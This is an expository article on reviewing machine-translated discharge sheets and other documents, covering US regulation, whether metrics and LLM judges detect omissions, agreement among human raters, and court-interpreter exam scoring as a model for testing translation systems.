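In American healthcare, the check is partly a legal duty. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, and the regulation under it covers language. The relevant part, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, appears in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online code. It allows machine translation but requires a qualified human translator to review the output in any of three cases:

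- The text is "critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of the person.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A discharge sheet that lists medicines and warning signs would normally meet all three. A bilingual doctor or nurse does not automatically count as a qualified translator, and error-detection software does not count at all. The software can therefore show the translator where to look, but a hospital can't skip the review even if the software finds no errors.

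The regulation does not specify when the review must happen. Lopez and colleagues read it as requiring review before the translation reaches the patient. According to *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, a summary of federal guidance by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, the review must take place "as soon as practicable". That wording seems to leave room for handing over an urgent sheet first, in which case a patient could act on an error before a reviewer catches it. The regulation also sets no tolerable error rate or standard for how thorough the review must be. Lopez and colleagues want regulators to add accuracy benchmarks, acceptable error rates and clear conditions for when a system may work without review.

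The review requirement was still in the code on July 20, 2026, despite recent changes to civil rights rules. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that contains the requirement, but only those that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections based on national origin, which cover language.

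Three days later, HHS narrowed its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act to intentional discrimination, so a policy no longer breaches them merely by affecting one group worse than another. The change does not alter the wording of Section 1557, but it removes a second way for the department to challenge poor language services. Neither law sets a duty to review translations in police stations or most courtrooms comparable to the one for healthcare.

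### Complacency, delay and missing reviewers

Critics of this approach doubt that reviewers will stay alert. A translator who has approved two hundred good sentences may skim the next one, and people learn to dismiss a detector's flags when six out of seven are wrong. Mehandru and colleagues cite research in which explanations of a program's output made people trust its mistakes more. If reviewers fix only 60% of the errors that the detector flags, they correct 9.6 of the 16 caught in the worked example, and the residual risk rises from 4 to 10.4 per 1,000 segments.

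Lopez and colleagues suggest occasionally asking translators to justify leaving a sentence unedited, much as hospital software asks doctors to justify overriding a warning about drug interactions. This proposal has not been tested in a trial, and people can learn to click through such prompts. A hospital could also directly measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in practice documents, as Chopra and colleagues did for software. The recall in the formula would then reflect the whole check, including the effect of reviewer fatigue.

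Delay is the most practical objection, since an emergency patient may have gone home before the reviewer finishes. The regulation requires language services that are "accurate and timely", but speed and accuracy can conflict. Lopez and colleagues reply that the system can produce a draft as soon as a clinician requests a translation, so the translator only has to edit. They concede that a poor draft can take longer to fix than a new translation takes to write. They therefore suggest starting with the languages and documents that a system handles well, such as routine discharge summaries in Spanish, and leaving harder ones to people. Hospitals can also have translators approve standard sentences in advance, so that only the patient-specific parts need review on the day.

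For some languages, a hospital may have nobody who can check a translation. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2026) lists difficulty finding interpreters for less common languages among the recurring problems in language services, alongside overreliance on machine translation. Lopez and colleagues recommend testing every language that a hospital's system will handle and pooling translated documents across institutions to improve the languages it translates poorly, but neither step provides a reviewer for a patient who is about to leave the hospital.

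Back-translation is the obvious fallback, because anyone who reads English can check the result. But it requires the program to translate well in both directions, and a language with few translators often has little text to train a program on. A garbled back-translation might then mean that the sheet is wrong, or only that the translation back into English failed. A cautious doctor would refuse most such sheets, including accurate ones, and the patient would leave with the English version.

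## Whether automatic evaluators notice omissions

The hospital example assumed a check that catches 80% of critical errors. That rate may be realistic for a garbled dose, which looks odd on the page, but a missing dose leaves no visible sign of an error. Both metrics and LLM judges have mostly performed poorly in tests on missing content, but few of these tests involve medical translation, and many used models that are now old.

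### Why a missing dose is hard to see

Suppose a discharge sheet says "Take one 5 mg tablet every morning with a full glass of water", and the translation leaves out "5 mg". A patient who still has 10 mg tablets from an earlier prescription could take twice the intended dose. Every word in the translation is correct, so an evaluator that checks only for wrong words will miss the omission.

Counting shared words doesn't help much either. All 11 words of the faulty translation appear in the 13-word reference, and the translation gets a BLEU score of 71 out of 100. "Take one 5 mg tablet each morning with a large glass of water" keeps the dose but scores only 48. BLEU's brevity penalty lowers the faulty translation's score by 17%, but the reduction would be under 3% if the same two words were missing from an 80-word passage.

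To find an omission, a judge has to check whether each piece of content in the original appears in the translation. FACET, the LLM judge that Kim and colleagues entered at WMT in 2026, checks accuracy separately from fluency, and its prompt instructs it to mark omissions in the original text, since the missing words are not in the translation. This gives FACET a way to record omissions but does not ensure that it detects them.

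Metrics trained on human ratings have few examples of omissions to learn from. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026) reports that in translations from WMT's 2024 contest, annotators marked only 0.2% of the characters as omitted in one language pair and 1.1% in another. *MetricX-24* (2024) describes addressing this by adding artificial bad translations, including some with missing content, to the training data. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes the same approach for the next version. This should help, at least with the kinds of omission included in the artificial data.

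### Tests on translated text

*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known collection of real omissions. Dale and colleagues ran a small version of Meta's translation model NLLB-200 in 18 translation directions, and professional translators marked the source words that had no counterpart in the output. The model rarely dropped anything from clean text, so the researchers added noisy online comments and deliberately picked many translations that existing detectors had scored badly. At least 17% of the translations in every direction had omissions, but because of this selection, the figure does not measure how often the model omits text in ordinary use.

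Detection programs then had to rank translations with more missing text as worse. They were generally less accurate at ranking omissions than at ranking hallucinations. The best detector used the translation model's internal workings to measure how much each source word had contributed to the output. If many words had contributed little, the translation had probably left something out.

Programs that compare the source and translation without looking inside the translation model can miss an omission because the rest of the text still matches. In one example, the English said that the discovery of a tomb had made its owner famous, and a second sentence added that the tomb was virtually undisturbed. The Spanish omitted the second sentence, but LaBSE, which measures similarity of meaning, still gave it 0.79. LaBSE gave only 0.48 to "Dios mío", a correct translation of "Jeez", so any cut-off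 that caught the omission would also have flagged the correct translation. The internal measure ranked the two correctly, giving 0.29 to the omission and 0.36 to the exclamation, but a hospital that buys translations from a commercial service usually can't access the model to compute it.

HalOmi also grades omissions by the number of missing words, and one or two missing words is the mildest level. On that scale, omitting "not" counts as less serious than omitting a three-word greeting. A detector could therefore do well on HalOmi and still be poor at finding the omissions that matter to patients.

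Newer metrics have trouble with the same data. *M²PO* reports a test of a large version of CometKiwi and of XCOMET, a version of COMET that also marks errors. The test compared their scores with a language model's estimates, on a scale from 0 to 100, of how much of the original's content each translation had kept. Both metrics were reliable when a translation kept nearly everything or almost nothing. Between about 30 and 80, their scores stopped following the amount of content kept, and fluent translations with parts missing often scored well. These findings depend on the language model's estimates, though the researchers checked those separately.

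Results from Classical Chinese are more encouraging. In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) planted one error at a time in English translations and tested whether metrics preferred the unaltered version. Every metric had blind spots, but COMET, XCOMET and MetricX-24 adequately detected missing subjects and objects. However, these omissions tend to break the grammar. A metric can mark down the altered sentence "Please allow me to persuade to remain neutral" for bad English without detecting that the name of a state is missing. The tablet instruction is still grammatical without "5 mg". The metrics also had a complete version to compare with the damaged one, whereas a hospital has only one translation to assess.

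Automatic metrics and human raters sometimes disagree about omissions that few doctors would worry about. Alastruey and colleagues describe a translation that dropped "man", used to address someone informally. Human raters scored it very low, and automatic metrics scored it much higher than expected. In most of the other cases the researchers examined, the metrics agreed with the raters.

Word alignment seems better suited to the problem. An alignment program links each word of the original to its counterpart in the translation, so a word without a counterpart may have been omitted. *OTTAWA* (2024) applied the idea to HalOmi, and the 2026 work on documents extends it to longer texts. But good translators often leave words without counterparts, because languages divide meaning among words differently. *M²PO* found word alignment less effective than a language model at catching partial errors.

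### Trained metrics on medical text

Metrics such as COMET are trained on ratings of translated news and other general text. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such metrics work as well on medical text. Linguists with medical experience marked errors in 21 systems' translations of biomedical abstracts, producing about 25,000 segment annotations in 11 language pairs.

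A metric's agreement with human raters depends partly on how hard the test set is, so Zouhar and colleagues compared each metric with simple word- and character-matching metrics on the same texts. Metrics trained on human ratings had a clear advantage on WMT's general texts. On the biomedical texts the advantage was much smaller, and for some metrics it disappeared. BERTScore, which isn't trained on human ratings, didn't show this decline. LLM judges of that period showed it too, though nobody outside the companies that built the models knew what data they were trained on.

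COMET was still the best metric on the biomedical texts in absolute terms, so the result doesn't justify going back to BLEU. It also improved quickly with relevant data. Kendall's τ, the measure of agreement with human raters, is 1 if the metric and the raters order every pair of translations the same way and 0 if they agree no more than by chance. A retrained COMET's τ rose from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 biomedical ratings and to 0.328 with 6,000, a number that a group of hospitals could collect.

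Even a higher correlation might not mean that the metric catches omissions. In the biomedical data, 66% of the errors were fluency errors and only 18% were accuracy errors, and the scoring weighted critical and major errors equally. A metric could agree quite well with these raters and still miss every omitted dose. Research abstracts also differ from discharge sheets, where most of the risk comes from short instructions.

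### When the reference is wrong too

If the human reference also lacks "5 mg", the faulty translation matches it and a complete translation loses points for the extra words. Such mistakes are plausible. Kim and colleagues, who built REBEAL, a benchmark of faulty references, report that human references in WMT's 2022 to 2024 contests had errors in 19% to 87% of segments, depending on the language pair. In each of the three 2024 language pairs they studied, at least one machine system scored better than the human reference.

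Kim and colleagues planted seven kinds of fault in references and left the machine translations unchanged. None of the seven is an omission, and the closest is a statement reversed by adding or removing a negation. With the reversed reference, each metric gave the same translation a higher score in only 2% to 7% of segments, and chrF fell by an average of 5.3 points out of 100. The changed negation did affect the metrics, but it lowered the scores of translations that hadn't changed.

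When the reference named the wrong person or place, XCOMET scored the translation higher than with the correct name in 27% of segments, and chrF did so in 98%. Kim and colleagues conclude that no metric detects such errors. They also found that swapping names reversed the ranking of up to 8 of 36 pairs of systems.

The chrF figures are suspicious, though. Scores rose by 43 points on average, and putting a wrong name in the reference seems unlikely to make it so much more similar to the translation. The rise was also larger when fewer names changed (49 points) than when many did (33 points). If the wrong names were causing the rise, changing more of them should have increased it. Perhaps the swapped references, which the language model GPT-5.5 wrote, also differed from the originals in other wording and happened to be closer to the machine translations. The results for the other metrics may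 have the same flaw.

Gain and colleagues argue that evaluators rely too heavily on references. A metric without access to the original can only measure agreement with another translation, and even a metric with access may make little use of it. Gain and colleagues tested COMET by scoring good translations, then scoring them again with either the original or the reference replaced by an unrelated sentence. For German to English, the average score was 0.890 with the correct texts, 0.846 with the wrong original and 0.428 with the wrong reference. Across all the language pairs, a wrong reference changed the score more than ten times as much as a wrong original.

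COMET's behaviour is reasonable as long as the reference is good, because agreement with a good reference is strong evidence that a translation is right, whatever has happened to the original. But a completely unrelated original hardly changes COMET's score, so two words that appear only in the original are unlikely to change it much either.

CometKiwi, a quality estimation metric that works without a reference, gave high scores to fluent translations with missing parts. Gain and colleagues want quality estimation to become the main way of judging adequacy. This would remove the problem of faulty references, but it may not catch omissions.

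### LLM judges and missing facts in clinical notes

The most detailed recent test of LLM judges concerns summaries, not translations. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. The researchers listed the facts in each transcript, prepared a note that contained them, and made copies with one fault each. The main evaluation used 293 notes with a fact removed, 202 with something added or altered, and 112 complete notes.

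Eight versions of an LLM judge read the transcript and scored both the faulty note and a matching note without the fault. A judge that guessed would score the faulty note lower half the time. Counting ties as half, the judges scored it lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when content had been added or altered, but in 50% to 63% when content had been omitted.

In practice, a judge must flag or pass a single note without a complete version of it for comparison. The eight judges were of no practical use for this task. Two flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete notes. Asking explicitly about completeness, using a score instead of a yes or no, and taking eight votes instead of one mostly raised or lowered both rates together.

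Fox and colleagues got better results by having the judge list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each was in the note. They tried this in two ways. The first used separate steps to list the facts, grade their importance and check each one, and it flagged a note if any critical fact was missing. The second used a single prompt, written by an automatic prompt-writing program, on a model that could reason at length.

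| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Notes with a critical omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges at up to 10% false alarms | 8.3% | – | 6.5% |
| Separate steps, flag any missing critical fact | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best method missed more than six in ten of the notes with omissions. If its rates held for translated segments, the hospital with 20 critical omissions in 1,000 segments would catch about 12 and miss 8, twice as many as in the example with 80% recall. It would also get about 61 false alarms.

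How the program combined its findings greatly affected how many omissions it caught. In a smaller test that Fox and colleagues had set aside, complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. One missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. With the same checks and a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a cut-off on that average caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6%.

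When the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, the single prompt caught only 7% of omissions and the chain of steps caught none. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since a reader can still find the fact. The single prompt's cut-off also did not work well on real notes from commercial products. It flagged every note that scored below 10 out of 10, but only 55.8% of the real notes that a review panel had cleared scored 10. A hospital would have to reset the cut-off using its own documents.

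Omissions could be easier to detect in translations than in summaries. A good clinical note leaves out much of what people said, and when Fox and colleagues widened their rule to include less important facts, it flagged 35.7% of the complete notes. A translation is supposed to keep everything, mostly in the same order, so a judge can check it sentence by sentence. But the judge has to work in two languages, and AbsenceBench, which Fox and colleagues cite, found that language models were far worse at finding deletions than insertions even when they saw the original and the edited copy side by side. The 36.9% is therefore a reason for caution about LLM judges, but it can't be used to estimate how many translation omissions they would catch.

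The results also depend on the model and how long it can reason. One of the eight simple judges, rerun on a Gemini model, flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the complete ones. Human reviewers also miss errors. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors, but they caught omissions about as often as other mistakes.

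### Checking a translation fact by fact

To apply the same method to the tablet instruction, a program would first list the facts in the original: one tablet, 5 mg, every morning, with a full glass of water. It would grade the importance of each fact before it processes the translation, then mark each one only as "present" or "absent" in the translation. If "5 mg" is critical and absent, the program would hold the sheet back and report the missing dose, so the reviewer knows what to add.

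*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) uses questions to check translations for people who can't read them. It extracts facts from the English original and writes questions about them, such as "How strong is the tablet?" A language model then answers each question twice, once from the original and once from a back-translation of the output. If the translation omitted the strength, the answers would be "5 mg" and something like "not stated", and a doctor who reads only English could see what was wrong.

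Ki and colleagues measured how much the two answers overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system worked well on planted errors, where overlap averaged 0.815 for misspellings and 0.496 for changes of meaning. On natural errors in Zouhar and colleagues' biomedical data, overlap averaged 0.736 for translations whose worst error was neutral and 0.688 for those with a critical error, a very small gap for deciding whether to hand over a sheet.

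In a simulation, AskQE made the same decision as human annotators about whether to accept a translation in 75.75% of cases, against 59.57% to 68.85% for three established quality estimation methods. However, one of the simpler rules that Ki and colleagues tried rejected a translation only if the number of differing answers passed a threshold of five, and it was right 74.19% of the time. The system asked an average of 3.4 questions per segment, so this rule can rarely have rejected anything. Accepting almost every translation was evidently nearly as accurate as using AskQE. (No people made decisions in the simulation, so it can't show whether doctors would use the questions more wisely than the averaged score.)

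Both methods depend on the list being complete. If no fact or question covers the dose, neither method will check for it. Both methods can also miss the connections between facts. A translation of "Take a second tablet only if the pain returns" could mention the second tablet and the returning pain but leave out "only if". A list of instructions, conditions and warnings would be safer than a list of separate details. AskQE also has the risks of back-translation.

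*M²PO* describes a simpler remedy, built for training translation models. A language model sorts each translation into one of four levels of faithfulness, and the quality score is multiplied by 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1 accordingly. A fluent translation with a score of 90 falls to 27 at the second-lowest level. This keeps good style from making up for a large omission, but a translation that omits only the dose might be placed at the second-highest level and keep 63 points.

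### A test that could settle the matter

Omissions are rare, so researchers testing automatic evaluators often create them by deleting content from correct translations. This gives them as many examples as they need, with a known answer for each, but deleting content cleanly is difficult. *XQ-MEval* instructs its human checkers to reject an example if anything outside the deleted part has changed. Fox and colleagues discarded 44% of their attempts to remove a fact completely from a note, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

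Dale and colleagues warn that results on artificial errors may not hold for natural ones, and AskQE's much weaker separation on natural errors fits that warning. A convincing test of current models would therefore need both kinds. Researchers could translate real discharge sheets with current systems and have two translators search independently for omissions, which clinicians would then grade. They could also take correct translations and remove a dose, a negation or a warning while keeping the sentences grammatical. The test should also include harmless omissions, such as a lost greeting, and complete but freely worded translations, because a judge that flags every departure from the original would be no use to a hospital.

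Each evaluator should see one sheet at a time, with its original, and use a cut-off set beforehand on other sheets. The most useful comparison would be between a plain LLM judge and one that lists and checks facts, both using the same model and the same limit on reasoning length. In Fox and colleagues' work, extra reasoning alone closed about half the gap between a plain judge and the fact-checking steps in the paired test, so if the limits differed, an improvement from longer reasoning could be mistaken for an effect of the fact list. A bilingual reviewer should check the same sheets, since a hospital needs to know whether the software finds omissions that its own staff would miss.

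## Whether judges agree on severity and whether one scale fits every setting

To test whether software finds dangerous omissions, people must first decide which omissions are dangerous. If two groups of clinicians disagreed, a detector could pass using one group's labels and fail using the other's. Severity weights and caps on critical errors have the same weakness because they also depend on people's judgments of severity.

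### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose that Dr. Khan and Dr. Reyes each read the same 100 translation errors and decide which are serious.

| | Reyes: serious | Reyes: not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan: serious | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Khan: not serious | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds excellent. But each doctor calls only ten errors serious, so they would agree about most of the harmless ones even if they chose at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two judges, corrects for this:

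kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each doctor had called half the errors serious and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.80.

A hospital would count 5 serious errors if both doctors had to call an error serious, and 15 if one doctor were enough.

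Krippendorff's alpha does the same job when there are more than two judges, when some ratings are missing, or when the ratings are numbers:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

With numerical scores, researchers often square the differences, so a disagreement between 5 and 1 counts sixteen times as much as one between 5 and 4. They conventionally require an alpha of at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

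### Agreement among clinicians

Flores and colleagues found that 63% of interpreting errors at a children's clinic had potential clinical consequences. They had first checked their agreement on two of the 13 transcripts, where kappa for whether an error had such consequences was 0.57. They then refined their definitions, recoded the same two transcripts and reached 0.99. One author coded the rest.

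The 0.99 is much less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had fitted their definitions to those two transcripts, which made close agreement almost inevitable. A fair test would have used a new transcript. The 0.57 is probably a better guide to how well two careful people agree when they apply such a definition to unfamiliar material. The 63% depends heavily on one person's judgement.

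Agreement was even lower in *Evaluating LingualAI*, which compared an AI interpreting app with certified interpreters. Nine bilingual clinicians scored recordings from 1 to 5, and alpha across all the qualities they rated was 0.31. It was 0.41 for terminology, 0.37 for adequacy and 0.26 for completeness. The low agreement on completeness is surprising, because whether something is missing should be more a matter of fact than whether a translation sounds natural.

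Alpha was low partly because nearly all the lines were good. At least three-quarters of the completeness scores were a perfect 5, so alpha depended on a small number of poor lines, much as kappa did for Dr. Khan and Dr. Reyes. The low figure is still a concern because the poor lines are the ones that could hurt a patient.

The clinicians also had no training session to align their standards, because the researchers wanted first impressions. The researchers think some clinicians were stricter than others. If so, the comparison between the app and the interpreters is still reasonably fair, since the same clinicians scored both. A rule such as "hold back anything below 4" would be less fair, because whether a patient got a translation would depend on who reviewed it.

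### Finding an error and grading it

Two judges can disagree because one missed an error or because they graded its severity differently. Most agreement figures combine these two causes. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Beyond Prompts*, a follow-up to the study that introduced the five-grade RATE scale.

Three professional translators independently marked errors in the same 600 English-to-Russian translations. The researchers treated two translators' marks as the standard and compared the remaining translator's marks with them. Of the serious errors in the standard, those graded 4 or 5, the remaining translator found 65.3% and graded 54.0% at 3 or higher.

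Out of 100 serious errors, the remaining translator missed about 35 and found another 11 but graded them 1 or 2. Missed errors were a bigger problem than underrated ones, even among trained professionals who spent a median of 14 minutes on each translation.

Language models had similar trouble with grading. With the researchers' best short prompt, GPT-5.4 found 74.7% of the serious errors, but this fell to 61.3% when counting only those it graded 3 or higher. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 72.2% to 56.8%. Both models found more of the serious errors than the human expert did, but they also undergraded slightly more of them than the expert.

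The two sets of expert marks contained almost the same number of serious errors per translation, 1.13 and 1.11, but the totals hide disagreements between the experts. These matter less for ranking systems than for a patient with one discharge sheet.

People with less training found fewer of the serious errors. Native Russian speakers with strong English but no translation training found 55.7% when they saw two translations of the same text together, and 49.8% when they saw one at a time. The WMT annotators, who had simpler guidelines and spent about 68 seconds on each translation, found 26.6%. The comparison somewhat favours the professional translators, because people with the same training set the standard everyone was measured against.

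Popov and colleagues' data contain only about six omissions in the 600 translations, too few to show whether judges agree about missing content. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), who work at Apple, provide better evidence in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*. They compared annotators on two sets of WMT data and on web pages in 70 language pairs. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect agreement, with no correction for chance.

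| | WMT 2023 | Web pages | WMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans, any error in the same place | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Two humans, major errors | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Two humans, minor errors | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Two humans, omissions | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and a human, major errors | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and a human, omissions | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

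The human annotators agreed poorly about omissions in all three collections. On the web pages, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the annotators about major errors slightly more than they agreed with each other. Almaghout and colleagues warn against concluding that the model could replace the annotators, because an unreliable standard is easy to match. Gemini 2.5 Flash is well behind current models, and it received no worked examples.

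Alpha for overall scores was below 0.667 for nearly every language pair. The clearest exception was translation from English into Egyptian Arabic at WMT 2025, where alpha between humans was above 0.90. About 60% of those translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. The guidelines told annotators to give anything in the wrong variety a zero, and the humans did. The models were given the same instruction but still scored accurate translations in the wrong variety highly, and their alpha with the humans was negative.

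The human judges agreed because a clear rule left them almost nothing to decide. But Modern Standard Arabic is the usual language of official documents in Egypt, and a patient in Cairo could probably follow a discharge sheet written in it. Judges can therefore agree almost perfectly that a translation is worthless even when its reader would have understood it.

### Who should judge

Few studies use translators, clinicians and patients together as judges. Translators are the best people to notice that "5 mg" has disappeared from a translation, clinicians know whether the missing dose matters, and patients know what they understood.

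Nápoles and colleagues came closest, since they had patients rate the interpreting and separate coders mark and grade the errors. The coders settled differences by discussion, replaying the tape if necessary. This probably produced better grades, but we can't tell from them how much the physicians disagreed at first. In *Evaluating LingualAI*, by contrast, clinicians had to notice the problems and judge their importance in one pass. In *Beyond Prompts*, translators did both, with no clinical question to answer.

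That study found that patients judge accuracy poorly when researchers simply ask how good the interpreting was. It would be more useful to ask patients what they intend to do, such as how many tablets they will take tonight and what they will take for a headache. A patient who answers "ibuprofen" reveals that a warning against it is missing, without having known about the warning. These questions would also detect harm from prose so awkward that the patient stopped reading. However, a clinician has to write them, because only a clinician would know to ask about ibuprofen.

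The figures from *Beyond Prompts* suggest spending more effort on finding errors than on debating grades. If each translator finds 65% of the serious errors and misses the rest at random, two working separately will together find about 88% (1 − 0.35²). The real figure would be lower because some errors are hard for everyone to find. Several clinicians, all given the same facts about the patient, could then grade the combined list independently.

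Expert marking is expensive. By the Russian study's estimate, one expert pass costs about $4.90 per translation, while a pass by someone without translation training costs less than 70 cents. Software could help experts find errors. When experts revised their marks after seeing an error report compiled by several language models, the average number of errors they marked per translation rose from 5.6 to 7.0, though serious errors rose only from 1.00 to 1.11. The study did not establish whether the added errors were real. Translators who start from the same machine-generated list will also agree more often, even where the list is wrong, so researchers who want to measure agreement should collect the translators' own marks first.

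### The same error in a police stop

A clinician would be the wrong judge of a translated police stop. In *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), the professional interpreter who blogs as rpstranslations recounts two American cases that ended in court. (The blogger has an obvious interest in showing that machines fail, and the cases are a selection of the worst.)

In September 2017, a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate to ask Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke little English, "Can I search the car?" The program produced "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which is closer to "Can I look for the car?" Cruz-Zamora agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. In June 2018, a federal court threw out the evidence because his consent had not been clear enough.

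A general-purpose annotator could reasonably grade that error as minor because the sentence is grammatical, only one verb is wrong, and a driver standing beside his car might guess what the trooper wanted. The court did not consider it enough that the driver might have guessed the meaning.

It is also unclear whose harm the grade should reflect. The mistranslation put the driver's right to refuse at risk, and the prosecution later lost its evidence because of it. Harm is easier to define in a hospital, where a doctor and a patient usually want the same thing from a translation, than in policing, where a trooper and a suspect may want opposite things.

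The other case began with a traffic stop in Pennsylvania in December 2018. Google Translate left some of the driver's long answers untranslated and turned another into nonsense about "a bear for the girl". The trooper carried on and obtained what he took to be consent to search, although he had professionally translated consent forms in his vehicle. In 2021, a Pennsylvania appeals court upheld the decision to exclude the evidence. People can at least recognise a nonsensical translation, but whether they then stop depends on how much they want to continue.

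Names can matter for reasons other than safety. Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, dropped its automatic subtitles in 2025 after they used the Chinese name for the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. The subtitles referred to the right islands, so an annotator checking only for the correct place might have marked no error.

A medical severity scale would also fit asylum interviews and emergency warnings poorly, for other reasons. An official who doubts an asylum seeker may compare several accounts of the same event. If a translation changes the date of an arrest from the 15th to the 16th, the applicant can seem to contradict an earlier statement. The same error would rarely matter in a medical history. A flood warning goes to thousands of people at once, and they have little time to act. Omitting "north of the river" could send some of them the wrong way. But waiting an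 hour for a perfect translation might be worse than sending a clumsy one immediately, and severity scales have no grade for lateness.

The usual definitions only partly cover these cases. Under the definition of a critical error in Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the mistranslated request to search the car would count only as a text unfit for its purpose. Al Sharou and Specia's definition includes legal consequences, but an annotator would have to know that consent must be clear to be valid.

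Different settings can therefore use the same names for the levels, but each needs its own description of which errors belong at the top level, written by people who know what happens after a translation is used. The resulting scores are not comparable across settings, because one critical error per thousand police questions is not equivalent to the same rate on discharge sheets.

### Scoring units in court interpreter examinations

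American courts avoid most arguments about severity in interpreter exams by deciding in advance which words and phrases a candidate must get right. Raters mark only those. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Examinee Handbook* (2024) describes the federal exam, which is for Spanish only. Test writers start from real court transcripts and documents and choose the words and phrases to be marked, called scoring units. For each unit they list at least one acceptable rendering and usually an unacceptable one. Federal lawyers review the texts and units for substance, while interpreters and linguists review the language. After a trial run, the writers replace units that cause confusion. Raters then listen to each candidate's recording and mark every unit right or wrong.

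The types of unit include names and numbers, legal terms, intensifiers such as "very", profanity that has to stay profane, and words that are easy to drop because of their position. For the last type, Oregon Courts give the example of "you know?" at the end of a witness's sentence. A medical interpreter could leave that out without affecting care, but a jury may form an opinion of a witness partly from such phrases. Court interpreters are also not allowed to summarise or add anything, so some of the alterations that helped families in intensive-care conferences would count as errors in court.

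The National Center for State Courts' *Court Interpreter Oral Examination* (2012) describes a similar examination, used by state courts, with 215 units. If the speaker says June 16 and the candidate says June 15, the unit is wrong, and raters don't have to decide whether the error is minor or major. Two raters mark each recording separately and then compare their marks. Even with right-or-wrong marking, they disagree on some units. They then consult a dictionary of earlier decisions, then published references, and sometimes a third person.

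A hospital could test translation systems in much the same way. Before seeing any output, clinicians would choose the units in the English discharge sheet: "5 mg", "every morning", the date of the appointment, and the whole of "Do not take ibuprofen with this medicine". A medical version should make negation a separate unit type, which the federal examination does not. Bilingual raters would then check whether each translation preserved each unit. System A would fail the ibuprofen unit because it dropped that sentence, while System B would pass every unit despite its eight awkward sentences.

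The best feature of this method is that raters can check for omissions directly, using a list of what the translation should contain. It also lets people debate severity while designing the test. Clinicians can discuss once whether the ibuprofen warning is essential, instead of leaving each annotator to decide alone later.

Some details of the court examinations would be dangerous to copy, though. Every unit counts the same, and candidates need only 80% to pass the federal oral examination or 70% on each part of the state one. In the state section on consecutive interpreting, where the candidate speaks after each statement, a candidate could get 27 of the 90 units wrong and still pass, even if all 27 were numbers. That may be acceptable for certifying a minimally competent human interpreter, who can ask a witness to repeat a figure. A hospital that uses a machine to translate dosing instructions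 should set a separate and much stricter limit on errors in essential units.

New Jersey's court interpreter tests also give the candidate the benefit of the doubt, which a safety test should not do for a translation system. New Jersey Courts' *How are the interpreter tests graded?* states that a unit counts as wrong only if every examiner agrees. Suppose two examiners each recognise a faulty rendering 80% of the time and judge independently. Requiring both to object catches 64% of the faults, while acting on either objection catches 96%. Acting on either objection also rejects more good renderings, nearly 10% if each examiner wrongly rejects 5%. A hospital can review the rejected renderings before blaming the system, but leniency is more justified for an interpreter whose career depends on the result.

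The examinations also don't score anything between the units. The state section on simultaneous interpreting, where the candidate speaks while listening, has 75 units in 800 to 850 words, or about one every 11 words. A candidate who invented a sentence between two units would lose no points. Translation programs sometimes invent content, so a hospital would need a separate check for additions. It would also have to keep the units secret and change them regularly, or developers could tune their systems to the test. A count of correct units also doesn't show what went wrong. North Carolina Courts published *Common Oral Interpreting Exam Performance Deficiencies* (2021) because the candidates' result forms contain no diagnosis.

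### Experiments that could settle these questions

The simplest useful study would repeat what Flores and colleagues did, but clinicians would agree on definitions using one set of translations, then grade errors in another set without conferring. If kappa stayed near 0.99, vague definitions would have been the main problem. If it fell back towards 0.57, better definitions alone would not be enough, and evaluators should report a range of serious-error rates instead of one number.

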